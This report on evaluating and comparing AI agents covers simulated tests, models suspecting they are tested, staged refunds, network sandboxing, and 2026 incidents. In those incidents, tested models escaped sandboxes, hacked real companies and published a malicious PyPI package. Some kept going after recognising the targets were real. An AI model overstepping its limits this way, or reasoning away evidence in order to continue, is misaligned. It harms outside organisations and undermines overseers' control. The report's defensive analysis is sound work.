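AISI designed the scenarios to provoke attacks and removed the usual safeguards, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use. Other tests put the models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks that produced 34 serious warnings about Astra's behaviour and 73 about Sol's. A shop that wants to know which model handles refunds more safely should therefore test both on that task.

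The AISI result seems repeatable. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported on eight models in November, with rates of 32% for Astra and 7% for Sol. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had the highest rate, at 60%.

### Models that suspect a test

The main objection to these methods is that a model may behave differently when it thinks nothing is real. Järviniemi and colleagues explain that the error can go either way. The model may attack more freely than it would in real life because it believes its targets are imaginary, so the test overestimates the danger, or it may behave better than usual because it thinks it is being tested, so the test underestimates it.

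In AISI's long simulations, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for Sol and under 10% for the other models. Microsoft's developers write that an agent does not know or care that a proxy is answering. This may be true for a single documentation page, but it does not hold for these simulations.

Astra and Sol received the same scenarios, but only one of them usually treated them as fake. This makes both the individual rates and the comparison between the models less reliable. Souly and colleagues accept that suspicion may explain part of Astra's higher rate and that they cannot say how much.

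They still have good reasons to take the result seriously. Astra often called the same target real at one point in a run and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked after deciding the target was probably real. Some of its evidence was also wrong. It once dismissed a file's fingerprint as fake because it supposedly had 63 characters, when it actually had 64. This suggests the model's talk of simulation was sometimes an excuse for the attack rather than the cause. Astra also broke its instructions, whether or not the targets were real.

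An experiment with Mythos 5, which had called a real person simulated, supports the same conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the model's working notes to include more and more evidence that its target was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 increasingly agreed that an attack would harm somebody when asked directly, but it attacked just as often when allowed to continue the task. At least for this model, statements about the target were a poor guide to behavior. The experiment was itself a simulation, so it is not conclusive.

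The opposite error, in which a model behaves well because it suspects a test, is harder to rule out. Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become safer or better at recognising the test.

*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, found a similar pattern. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash seemed to suspect a test, it acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes, compared with 39% otherwise. Two other models with public weights also acted unsafely less often when suspicious. But suspicion may not be the cause, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may make a model more careful as well as more suspicious. In one episode, a model wrote that it was probably in a test and considered refusing, but went ahead with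 the task.

Experiments that directly change how much a model suspects it is being tested give mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several. In one, making models more or less aware of a test changed how safely they behaved, but the size and direction of the effect varied by model. In another, adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers. The evidence supports the objection as a reason for doubt, especially about Astra, but evaluators cannot use it to correct a score.

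### Making simulations more realistic

Evaluators can make a simulation harder to recognise without connecting it to anything real. Souly and colleagues gave the model that wrote the replies a tool for calculating file fingerprints and let it correct its mistakes. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes simpler fixes to a simulated space habitat, such as realistic names and dates, and a clock that moves forward with each action. Afterwards, the agents stopped calling the habitat a simulation in their reports, but they may still have suspected it was one, since the reports contain only what the agents chose to write.

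Greater realism can also change the result. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites tests of Google's Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell almost to zero once the environments were more realistic and contained fewer nudges towards misbehaviour. The test itself probably caused some of the earlier sabotage, but the researchers changed the realism and the nudges together, so the separate effect of each is unclear.

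The most convincing approach starts with real work. When Williams and colleagues replayed past conversations, the new model suspected a test about as often as models do in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. A shop could do the same by removing customers' details from last month's orders, loading the orders into a simulated payment service, and giving the models the original requests. This would probably be realistic enough for routine refunds.

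The case is weaker for rare and dangerous tasks. Astra called its tool results fabricated in most runs even after AISI had made its simulation more realistic. The task itself may also raise suspicion. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that people do not yet give models many of the high-stakes jobs that evaluators worry about, so a model could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the environment is. Connecting the model to live systems would not remove that clue, and it would put real people at risk.

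## Putting the chosen result into effect

Suppose the staff member has picked model B's refund from the three. The customer has received nothing yet, because B's refund and email are still staged effects. Before releasing them, the software should show them to the staff member, ask about anything unusual and check that the order hasn't changed since B read it.

### Choosing a candidate and approving its actions

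The staff member's choice means that B's attempt is better than the other two, but it may still contain something they would refuse if asked. Suppose B proposed the right refund and wrote the kindest email, but also decided to buy the customer a $12 return label. A staff member who read only the three emails, or watched only the last screen of each replay, may not know about the label. If the shop treats the choice as permission for everything B did, it pays $12 that nobody agreed to spend. Adding candidates does not solve this, because every attempt might include buying a label.

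Asking the staff member to approve every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent. A run can take dozens of steps, and anyone who has to click "approve" at each one will probably stop reading the requests. Most steps only look something up or change the candidate's own working copy, so the software can separately list the few that affect anyone outside the run.

| B's staged effect | Destination | Depends on | Permission |
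|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 | The customer's card | The order record | Covered by the task |
| Buy a return label for $12 | A shipping company | B's own decision | Ask the staff member |
| Send an email | The customer | The refund and the label | Covered by the task |

The shop can approve in advance whatever the task plainly requires, such as one refund up to the price of the order and one email to that customer. The staff member then only has to decide on the label. They should see the list while comparing the candidates, since the extra $12 may change which one they prefer.

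Refusing one item can make another wrong. If B's email mentions an attached label and the staff member refuses the label purchase, the software must not send the email unchanged. The staff member has to correct the email or pick another candidate, and the software needs a record that the two items are connected.

### How Cordon checks a whole task

Cordon, a runtime Chen and colleagues described in June 2026, records such connections. It groups everything an agent does for one task into a "semantic transaction" and decides whether to commit it as a whole. A transaction can span several exchanges with the model, including failed attempts and retries.

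Cordon tracks where data came from by labeling each result, whether it is a file, a command's output or a summary. When a later step uses that result, Cordon links the two. In the earlier example of a log containing a secret key, the links run from the log to the summary to the Slack message. They remain even if the summary rewords the secret, while a filter searching for the exact key would miss the reworded version. In the shop, a link would run from the label purchase to the email that mentions it.

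Cordon also records delegated authority, meaning what the user has allowed the agent to do for this task. The authority covers particular resources, destinations and kinds of action, and it expires. When a person approves a held action, the approval applies only to that action, at that destination, within a set time, so approving one $12 label would not allow B to buy a second.

The staged effects wait in Cordon's outbox. Each has an identifier to prevent a duplicate release after a crash, and a status such as pending, released or aborted. Cordon may commit transaction T only if

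commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here E is the set of external effects, all of which must still be waiting. W and D are the files the agent wrote and deleted, which Cordon must still be able to restore. Cₜ is the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time t, so a permission that the shop withdraws during the review no longer counts. If the transaction passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the approved effects. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels the effects.

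One test case shows why it helps to check the whole task. An agent runs a clean-up command inside a folder it is allowed to change, so a sandbox would not block the command. Cordon stages the deletions and aborts before any real file is deleted, because there are more deletions than the policy permits.

Cordon stopped the harm in all 45 of Chen and colleagues' risky workflows. When the testers approved every request, it asked for an average of one approval per workflow, and the mean time per task rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. That seems a tolerable number of requests, but the answers followed set policies, such as approving everything, so the test does not show how carefully a busy employee would read each request.

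Cordon did not noticeably reduce success on ordinary tasks. The agent scored 90% with it and 87.5% without it on part of tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark. On a set of command-line tasks, it scored 100% both with and without Cordon.

### ACID-Agent commits one step at a time

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, apply similar ideas to smaller units of work. Their system, ACID-Agent, analyses collections of data files. ACID stands for four guarantees that databases traditionally offer: a transaction takes effect completely or not at all (atomicity), obeys the database's rules (consistency), doesn't interfere with others running at the same time (isolation) and survives a crash once committed (durability).

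ACID-Agent explores the data, writes and runs code, then validates the result. It adds the step to its workspace and memory only if the step passes. Otherwise it discards the step and tries again, up to twice.

Cordon mostly checks permissions and where data came from, while ACID-Agent checks whether the code rests on evidence. A small second model calculates how likely it finds a piece of code y, made up of n tokens (short chunks of text), given some context c:

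confidence(y | c) = exp((1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | c, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

ACID-Agent calculates this twice, with and without the findings from its exploration in the context. If the two values are close, the code probably makes little use of the findings, so the system tries again. It also retries after ordinary errors or when a model's review finds a problem.

Sun and colleagues tested ACID-Agent on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks. With both agents running Qwen3.5, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code scored 64.0%, but ACID-Agent needed 22.8 coding steps per task instead of 9.4. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, the gain shrank to about 3 points and the cost per task rose from $0.12 to $0.61.

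Discarding failed steps seems to improve the work. On KramaBench's environmental tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when the researchers left failed steps in the workspace and memory.

Chen and colleagues counted harmful effects that Cordon stopped, while Sun and colleagues scored answers to questions about data, with no payments or messages waiting for release. Sun and colleagues also propose running competing agents in separate environments and selecting the most promising result, but they did not test this.

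Committing each step works for data analysis because a later step can correct an earlier one, but it would not suit refunds or emails.

### When a colleague has already paid the refund

The three models read the order at 10:00, when the shop had refunded nothing. At 10:20, while the staff member is still comparing emails, the customer phones and a colleague refunds the $40 by hand. The staff member picks B at 10:30. If the software then issues the refund as B recorded it, the shop refunds the customer twice.

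Most of the safeguards described so far would not notice.

| Check | Does it stop the second $40? |
|---|---|
| The staff member reads B's staged effects | No, the list still looks correct |
| The software checks B's permissions | No, B may still refund $40 |
| The provider rejects repeated identifiers | No, the colleague's refund has a different one |
| The software reads the order again before release | Yes, unless the colleague pays just after the read |
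| The provider pays only if it has refunded nothing so far | Yes, if it supports such requests |

The shop therefore needs to read the order again just before release. While B works, the software saves the facts behind B's proposal, such as the order's price, the amount already refunded and the customer's email address. It later compares these with the provider's and the shop's current records. At 10:30 the amount refunded is $40 instead of $0, so the software stops.

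The check before release should compare only facts that affect the proposed actions. If any change to the order cancelled the release, a colleague's note about packaging would block a correct refund.

Even if the shop rechecks the refund total just before paying, the colleague could issue a refund in the brief gap between the check and the payment. The shop can close this gap with a conditional request, which asks the provider to refund $40 only if the total refunded is still $0. The provider then checks and pays in a single operation. If the provider doesn't accept such requests, the shop can send every refund, including those made by hand, through its own software and have it process refunds for the same order one at a time.

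Some providers also refuse to refund more than the customer originally paid. This would stop a second full refund to the same card, but a shop that owed only $20 of the $40 could still pay the $20 twice.

Atomix also compares the order with the version B read, but it might not detect a refund that the colleague makes on the provider's own website. Cordon's standard checks would probably miss this refund too, because B's permissions have not changed. Chen and colleagues do not describe rereading an outside service before release, and they acknowledge that Cordon's protection may not cover services that change during a task. The shop could add this step as an extra validation rule.

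When the check fails, the software should hold both the email and the refund and tell the staff member what changed. The colleague may have promised the customer something else on the phone, so B's email could now be wrong. In this case, the staff member should probably discard all three candidates.

### Releasing the effects in order

If nothing has changed, the software requests the refund first. It should send B's email only after the provider accepts the refund, because the email tells the customer that the money is on its way. This order should apply even if B wrote the email first.

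A system can apply file changes all at once, but it can't do the same with a refund through a payment provider and an email through a mail server. If the refund succeeds but the email fails, the software should retry only the email.

A crash is hardest to handle just after the software has requested the refund, when the provider may or may not have paid it. Cordon resends a request only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Otherwise it records the uncertain state for someone to resolve. The shop could look up the refund's identifier in the provider's records before trying again.

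The software should cancel the staged effects of models A and C as soon as the staff member picks B, so that a stray click can't release a second refund. But it should keep their work until B's release succeeds, because if the provider rejects B's refund, the staff member may want to use A's email offering store credit.

### Applying a winning code change

While the staff member compares the three models' repairs to the shop's refund code, a colleague might edit the same file in the main copy of the project.

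Cursor's `/apply-worktree` command has an agent bring the winner's changes into the main folder. The agent can make mistakes in the transfer even if the winning code is good. David Gomes of Cursor said in a 2026 talk, *Replacing 12K LoC with a 200 LoC Skill*, that the company keeps the agent's instructions on its servers and can revise them without the user installing an update.

In a spring 2026 forum thread, */apply-worktree requires approval*, a user complained that they now had to approve the agent's commands and that the agent often failed to apply any changes. The old Apply button had worked instantly. Cursor replied that it was moving worktree handling back into the program.

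The approvals in that thread were for commands the agent needed to run, so they are a poor substitute for reviewing the result. A user can approve a copy command without knowing whether the code it copies is good.

Cursor's documentation does not explain what `/apply-worktree` does if the main copy has changed. Users of the older Apply button reported problems in this situation. In *How to properly use Worktree and do tasks in parallel?*, a user deliberately made conflicting changes in two worktrees and applied the first. Applying the second triggered a conflict warning, and when the user chose a manual merge, the first set of changes disappeared. In *Wrong merge conflicts (possibly only in multi-agent)*, another user got a conflict because the second transfer included changes already in the main copy. Cursor acknowledged that bug. These reports don't show how often these failures happen,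 and Cursor may have fixed them since.

AiderDesk, another coding tool, uses a more careful procedure, described in its *Git Worktrees* documentation. It first checks for conflicts, sets aside uncommitted edits in both copies and records the current versions so the user can return to them. It then applies the winner's changes on top of the latest main copy, merges them and restores the edits it had set aside.

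Git reports a conflict only when the edits overlap. If a colleague renames the "amount" column to "amount_cents" in one file while B's repair uses the old name in another, Git can merge the two without a warning, and the refund code will then fail. The staff member reviewed B's repair against older code, so the shop should rerun its tests on the merged version before using it.

The reviewer also needs to see the same changes that the tool will apply, because otherwise they could approve one version of the code and get another. Cursor confirmed in *Asking for updates in a parallel generation / worktree does not work as expected* that its review card showed only the latest round of changes, not the full difference from the main copy. The user's workaround was to apply everything, look at it and undo it. Another user reported in *Can't Apply All Changes from Worktree Chat* that the tool applied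 only the most recently edited files.

In Windsurf's Arena Mode, the vote also discarded the losing conversations, so a user whose merge later failed could not simply return to the runner-up's conversation. For ordinary worktrees, at least, the user brought changes into the main project in a separate step, which gave them time to check the result. Cognition's *Overview* does not explain how the "merge" button for this step handles a main copy that has changed.

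Cline, another coding agent, shows the user which branch and files it will remove before it deletes a worktree, because it can't restore them. The shop should delete a worktree only after the winning repair has passed its tests in the main copy.

### Running the winner again

The shop could do without staged effects by running the three models in a simulation, then running the winner again with real tools. The second run would use current information, so at 10:30, for example, the model could find the colleague's refund and do nothing.

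However, the staff member chose one particular attempt, and the same model may not repeat it. It might write a colder email, refund $35 or buy a label that it did not buy the first time.

Sun and colleagues measured this kind of variation by running agents three times on the environmental tasks from KramaBench. Claude Code averaged 63.9%, and its scores on the same task typically varied by about 31 points around their average. If each task could only pass or fail, roughly 30 to 40% of the tasks would have passed in some runs and failed in others. ACID-Agent's scores typically varied by about 19 points, so its repeated runs still differed even with validation. A simple refund would probably vary less than these data-analysis tasks, though its wording could still change.

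Releasing the recorded actions gives the shop the refund and email that the staff member reviewed. If a fresh read shows that the order has changed, the release stops. A second run with real tools could do something new before anyone can review it.

A second run makes sense when the recorded actions can no longer work, for example because a chosen flight has sold out. That run is a new candidate, so the system should hold its effects until somebody has reviewed them. For a smaller change, such as a fare that has risen from $310 to $318, the software can ask the person to approve the new price. The staff member should also review any retry that Atomix schedules after finding a changed order.

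## Closing the network, and the tests that reached real companies

Held refunds and simulated services work only if the network is closed, because an agent that can reach the real payment provider can bypass them. Between January and July 2026, several models broke into real companies' systems during security tests because the testers had left a connection open by mistake.

### Denying traffic by default

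Egress is network traffic that leaves the sandbox. An operator can block specific destinations and allow the rest, as CoArena does with private network addresses, or allow only a short list of destinations. The short list is safer because nobody can name in advance every website where an agent could do harm.

For tests of hacking ability, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends a list with a single entry, the API for sending text to the model and receiving its replies. The key to that API stays outside the sandbox. The shop's list would contain the model's API and a simulated payment service.

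Letting an agent reach a network destination also permits every action it can take there. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports this warning from Anthropic's documentation, which advises operators to permit only the destinations a task needs and to review the list regularly. If the shop lets its models reach the real email service to read the customer's message, they may also be able to send messages.

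Package downloads raise the same problem for programming tasks. An agent with access to a public package registry may be able to publish software there as well as install it. The operator can keep approved packages on a local server that accepts no uploads, and let the sandbox reach only that server. If one candidate needs a missing package, the operator should add it for all candidates to keep the comparison fair.

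Name lookups are easy to overlook. Before a program connects to a website by name, it requests the site's numeric address from a name server. That request can carry data out of the sandbox even when a firewall blocks all web traffic. A sandbox should use a private name server that lists only the test's own machines and returns "no such name" for every other request.

Real passwords and keys should stay outside the sandbox too, like the payment key in the refund adapter. If the network turns out to be open, a model that finds the real provider still can't log in.

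Test builders often invent a company for the models to work on, and its name may already be in use. Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, normally checks for this, but it admits in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it missed a little-known website whose domain matched one of its fictional companies. It now plans to repeat the check before each run, because people register new domains all the time.

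Internet standards also reserve a few domain endings, such as ".example" and ".test", that nobody can register. But these endings make it obvious that the company is fictional, and an agent with internet access could still search for a real company with a similar name. A safe name is therefore only a backup for a closed network.

### Checks before the first run

Before any agent runs, the operator should try to get out of the sandbox. The operator should try to reach an outside address from every machine in the test, both by domain name and by IP address, using every password an agent could find there. This includes the target machines, because an agent that gains control of a target can use its connections.

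Anthropic asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model look for weaknesses, first by reading the sandbox's settings and then by trying to escape. The model does this under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and it has to stop and report if it succeeds. For three models handling a refund, a short script that tries each route out and confirms that every attempt fails is probably enough. The shop should run it again after any change to the setup.

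Operators should also confirm that an agent can finish the task inside the sandbox. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way to complete it, which can take them outside the sandbox.

### What Anthropic disclosed in July

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs in which Anthropic's model Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

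All six runs took place in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular built. In these exercises, the testers hide a piece of information (the "flag") on a machine in a fictional network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic ran the models without the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what they could do.

Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. Internet access was actually available because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed. The prompt also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

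Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the model attacked the right target for about 1,800 actions without success, then looked for anything else belonging to the company. It found a real business with almost the same name. The model downloaded user records from that business, modified some and deleted an account.

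Three other runs of the same test reached the same business. Across the four runs, the model took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run, it eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop. In two of them, it decided that the business must be part of the exercise.

**Claude Mythos 5** tried to reach its target by publishing a harmful software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Early on, it reasoned that if the internet was real, this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

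Mythos 5 spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account so it could publish a package. It needed an email address, which required a phone number, and it tried and failed to find money to pay for one. It eventually found a free email provider that worked. The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. The model mistook the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

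**An unnamed research model**, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. It then scanned about 9,000 possible replacements. It decided that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet and that the neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets, and it broke into outsiders' systems. When it recognised a real company, it declared that company out of bounds and stopped.

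Opus 4.7 reached the internet through a direct connection from its own machine, Mythos 5 through credentials it found during the task, and the research model through the machines it had been told to attack. Checking the agent's own machine might have caught only the first route.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review, and identified the three incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

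### How often it happened

Six runs in 141,006 is one in 23,501. If every run carried that risk independently of the others, the chance of at least one such run in n would be

P = 1 − (1 − 1/23,501)ⁿ

For 10,000 runs, this comes to about 35%. A fault that almost never appears in a single run is therefore fairly likely to appear in a large batch, and Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. Six cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 64,000 to one in 11,000, which would put the chance for 10,000 runs between about 14% and 60%.

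But four of the six runs were not independent. They shared a scenario, with the same open connection and the same real business whose name resembled the target's. Counting those four as one event gives three events in 141,006 runs, which lowers the chance of at least one in 10,000 runs to about 19%.

The risk was concentrated in a few faulty tests, but that figure still spreads it evenly over all of them. Suppose one run in 100 of a faulty scenario reaches a real company. Running that scenario 500 times would give a 99% chance of at least one break-in, while 10,000 runs of properly sealed scenarios might carry almost no risk. An operator learns more by looking for such faults in its own setup than by applying Anthropic's average.

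The figure also covers only the cases Anthropic detected, and the company's first search missed one. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it had found in August while assembling records for an outside review. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. By the end of the run, it had tried to give up seven more times and had also broken into an outsider's machine, changed the system's settings and read one person's private information.

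This brings the total to seven runs. The first search had apparently left out the set of records that contained the new case, so the rate is not seven in 141,006. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

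Seven in 481 million records is about one in 69 million, but this rate is lower mostly because the total includes many records from training and other work unrelated to hacking. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, which is consistent with Anthropic's original figure but too imprecise to confirm it.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model and its tools. An alignment failure would mean the model itself acted against what its developers wanted.

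There was a reasonable case for this view. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and asked them to attack something. The connection was open, so the models did not have to break out of anything. The newest of the three stopped when it recognised a real company.

Even so, the July account contained evidence against it. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the system was real, so a false belief about the environment cannot explain why it continued. Mythos 5 had worked out that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, and then went ahead on weak grounds. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

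By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and said it should not have used what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed. It now blames two faults in the models as well as the open network. One is biased reasoning, or reading the evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. The other is recklessness, or continuing a task even when this could cause harm.

The evidence for bias is fairly direct. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's output had clearly identified only 1% of them as real. The model could evidently recognise a real system, but failed to once it was committed to its plan.

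Anthropic also edited the records of the runs, restarted the models from chosen points and watched what they did next.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | About 45% went ahead, as they did without the signs |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that a machine was on the public internet | None used the original route to PyPI, but 22% looked for a simulated one |
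| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the task's limits just before the next step | 90% stopped |
| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three steps earlier | 40% stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the business was years old | 67% still used the real site, against 69% with no change |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% still used it, mostly just to read pages |
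| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | None used it |

At one point in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays without the added signs and 88% with them, but the signs made it no less likely to act. AISI's experiment, in which researchers edited the same model's notes, had a similar result. Whether the business was real made little difference to what Opus 4.7 did, but it mostly held back once it had evidence that nobody had given permission.

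The replays also weaken the most hopeful finding from July, that the research model backed away after recognising a real company. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point of recognition, it backed away within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays. Its restraint in the original run therefore looks partly like luck, although it might have stopped later in some of the other replays.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise to test newer models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake. Because the environment was fake and the testing software was designed to provoke bad behaviour, these rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use.

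These findings are limited because other models imitated the computers' replies in the longer replays and graded most of the results, and because Anthropic was investigating its own products. Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if the models were simply misinformed.

The two explanations concern different things, so I would not choose between them. Anthropic still believes that a properly closed network would have prevented all four incidents, and that seems right regardless of the models' reasoning. The models' behaviour determined how much harm the open connection caused. An operator can test a firewall far more thoroughly than a model's judgement, so securing the network should come first.

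After the July disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned against drawing too narrow a lesson from the operational explanation. It argued that, whatever the cause, a company that uses agents needs to know whether they could do real harm if an assumption about their boundaries proved wrong, and whether anyone would notice in time.

### Telling a model that it has no internet access

Anthropic meant its statement that the models had no internet access to be true. When it was false, it gave the models a reason to dismiss evidence that they were online. A model that accepted the statement would conclude that any website it reached was part of the simulation, however realistic the site looked.

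Anthropic now asks evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. The instruction still applies if somebody leaves a connection open, and following it does not require the model to determine whether the internet is real.

Prompts should also name the systems and actions that a task covers. Irregular told the models where in its own network to find the target, but that did not prohibit them from looking elsewhere. In two of the incidents, this omission probably mattered more than the false statement. Opus 4.7 had identified the business as real, and the early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as a simulation. Both treated whatever they could reach as part of the exercise.

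As in AISI's simulation, clear instructions reduce the risk without removing it. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that, in a later test of Claude models in deliberately weakened sandboxes, explaining the rules cut boundary crossings by 68 to 96%. Mythos 5's replays suggest that a model can also stop taking a limit into account after a few more steps, so a single sentence at the start of a long run may not be enough.

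A model also needs an acceptable way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times before its session ended. In another set of replays, Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It gave up within four steps of discovering that its target was gone in every replay.

The shop could tell its models to refund this order only through the refund tool, to contact no other service, and to stop and report if the tool fails. It should not add that no real customers are involved. That wouldn't improve the refund, and if a request did reach the real provider, it would give the model a reason to dismiss evidence that this had happened. The prompt doesn't need to mention that the payment service is simulated either.

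### Meta, OpenAI and a dispute over counting

OpenAI was also affected. On 4 August, it disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test by Irregular (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI, too, had told its models that they had no internet access. The site's domain matched the name of the fictional target, and the model found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular had found no damage beyond the site's own data.

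Semafor reports that Meta's models also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. ComplexDiscovery also links Meta's disclosure to Irregular's environments. Irregular writes that the matching domain affected "a few" of its customers but does not name them, so other companies may also have been affected.

Irregular explains that the scenario tested whether a model could help a dishonest employee get into a company's database. In the vast majority of runs, the models stayed inside the simulation. The few that left usually did so late, often after hundreds of steps, which made these cases hard to spot in records full of simulated attacks.

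Irregular argues that the break-ins reveal little about any particular model, because the site had weak security and most leading models could have got in. That explains why the attacks succeeded, but not the difference in behaviour between the models that tried to enter the site and those that did not.

The company also maintains that the disclosures all refer to one underlying issue and are not materially separate incidents. A critic quoted by The Record replied that incidents with a shared root cause are still separate incidents. Anthropic's account supports the critic, since its three July incidents each involved a different scenario and a different organisation. Someone repairing the tests might reasonably count a single fault, but each organisation that a model broke into had to check its own data and systems.

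The number of victims may also matter legally. Lawyer Ilia Kolochenko argues in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* that prosecutors would have to investigate if a victim filed a criminal complaint. Whether they would bring charges presumably depends on the country and what the testers knew.

### The pause and the outside review

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Both kinds of evaluation and most of the paused training had resumed by 31 August.

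During the pause, Anthropic built a monitor that watches for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent internal tests and found several badly configured sandboxes that models had made use of, although none led to a break-in elsewhere. Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor.

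METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It allows METR to read records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. This access matters because almost everything known about the incidents comes from the companies involved. Separately, METR (2026) reported finding no evidence of agents hacking outsiders in an initial scan of its own evaluations.

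No findings from the investigation of the hacking incidents seem to have appeared by the end of November 2026. METR's 5 November report about Anthropic concerns the company's use of AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the investigation.

### What carries over to comparison runs

All four incidents happened in capability tests. In each run, one copy of Claude worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours on a task that required it to attack something. The usual filters were off, and nobody was going to pick a winner and use its work. None of this is true of three models preparing a $40 refund, so the rate of one in 23,501 can't be used to estimate how often they would cause trouble.

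A shared fault is also a danger in comparison runs, because every candidate receives the same task and usually the same kind of sandbox. If the shop's simulated payment service mistakenly forwards requests to the real provider, all three models can issue real refunds. Using models from different companies would not help much, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both reached real websites from Irregular's simulation.

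An open network can also distort comparisons between models. Inside the real company's system, Opus 4.7 found users with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI runs had left behind. Later runs therefore probably faced a different target from earlier ones, even though each had its own sandbox. Irregular usually tests a new model alongside an older one, so leftovers like these could affect the result as well as harm the company.

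The research model and the early version of Opus 4.6 both looked elsewhere after their targets became unreachable. Similarly, if the simulated payment service crashes during the shop's comparison, a model might look for the real one. The shop's software should stop all three runs and restart them once the simulated service is working.

Choosing a winner adds a risk that these tests did not have. Suppose the simulated service is down and two models report that they could not make the refund, while the third reaches the real provider and returns a confirmation. A staff member who sees only the results would choose the third, because it appears to be the only one that did the job. Before staff choose, the shop should check the network log and remove any candidate that tried to leave the sandbox. It should also accept it as a legitimate result when a model stops and explains why clearly.

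This check cannot replace blocking the connection. The PyPI package was public for only about an hour, but 15 systems ran it, and a judge who arrived later could not have undone that.

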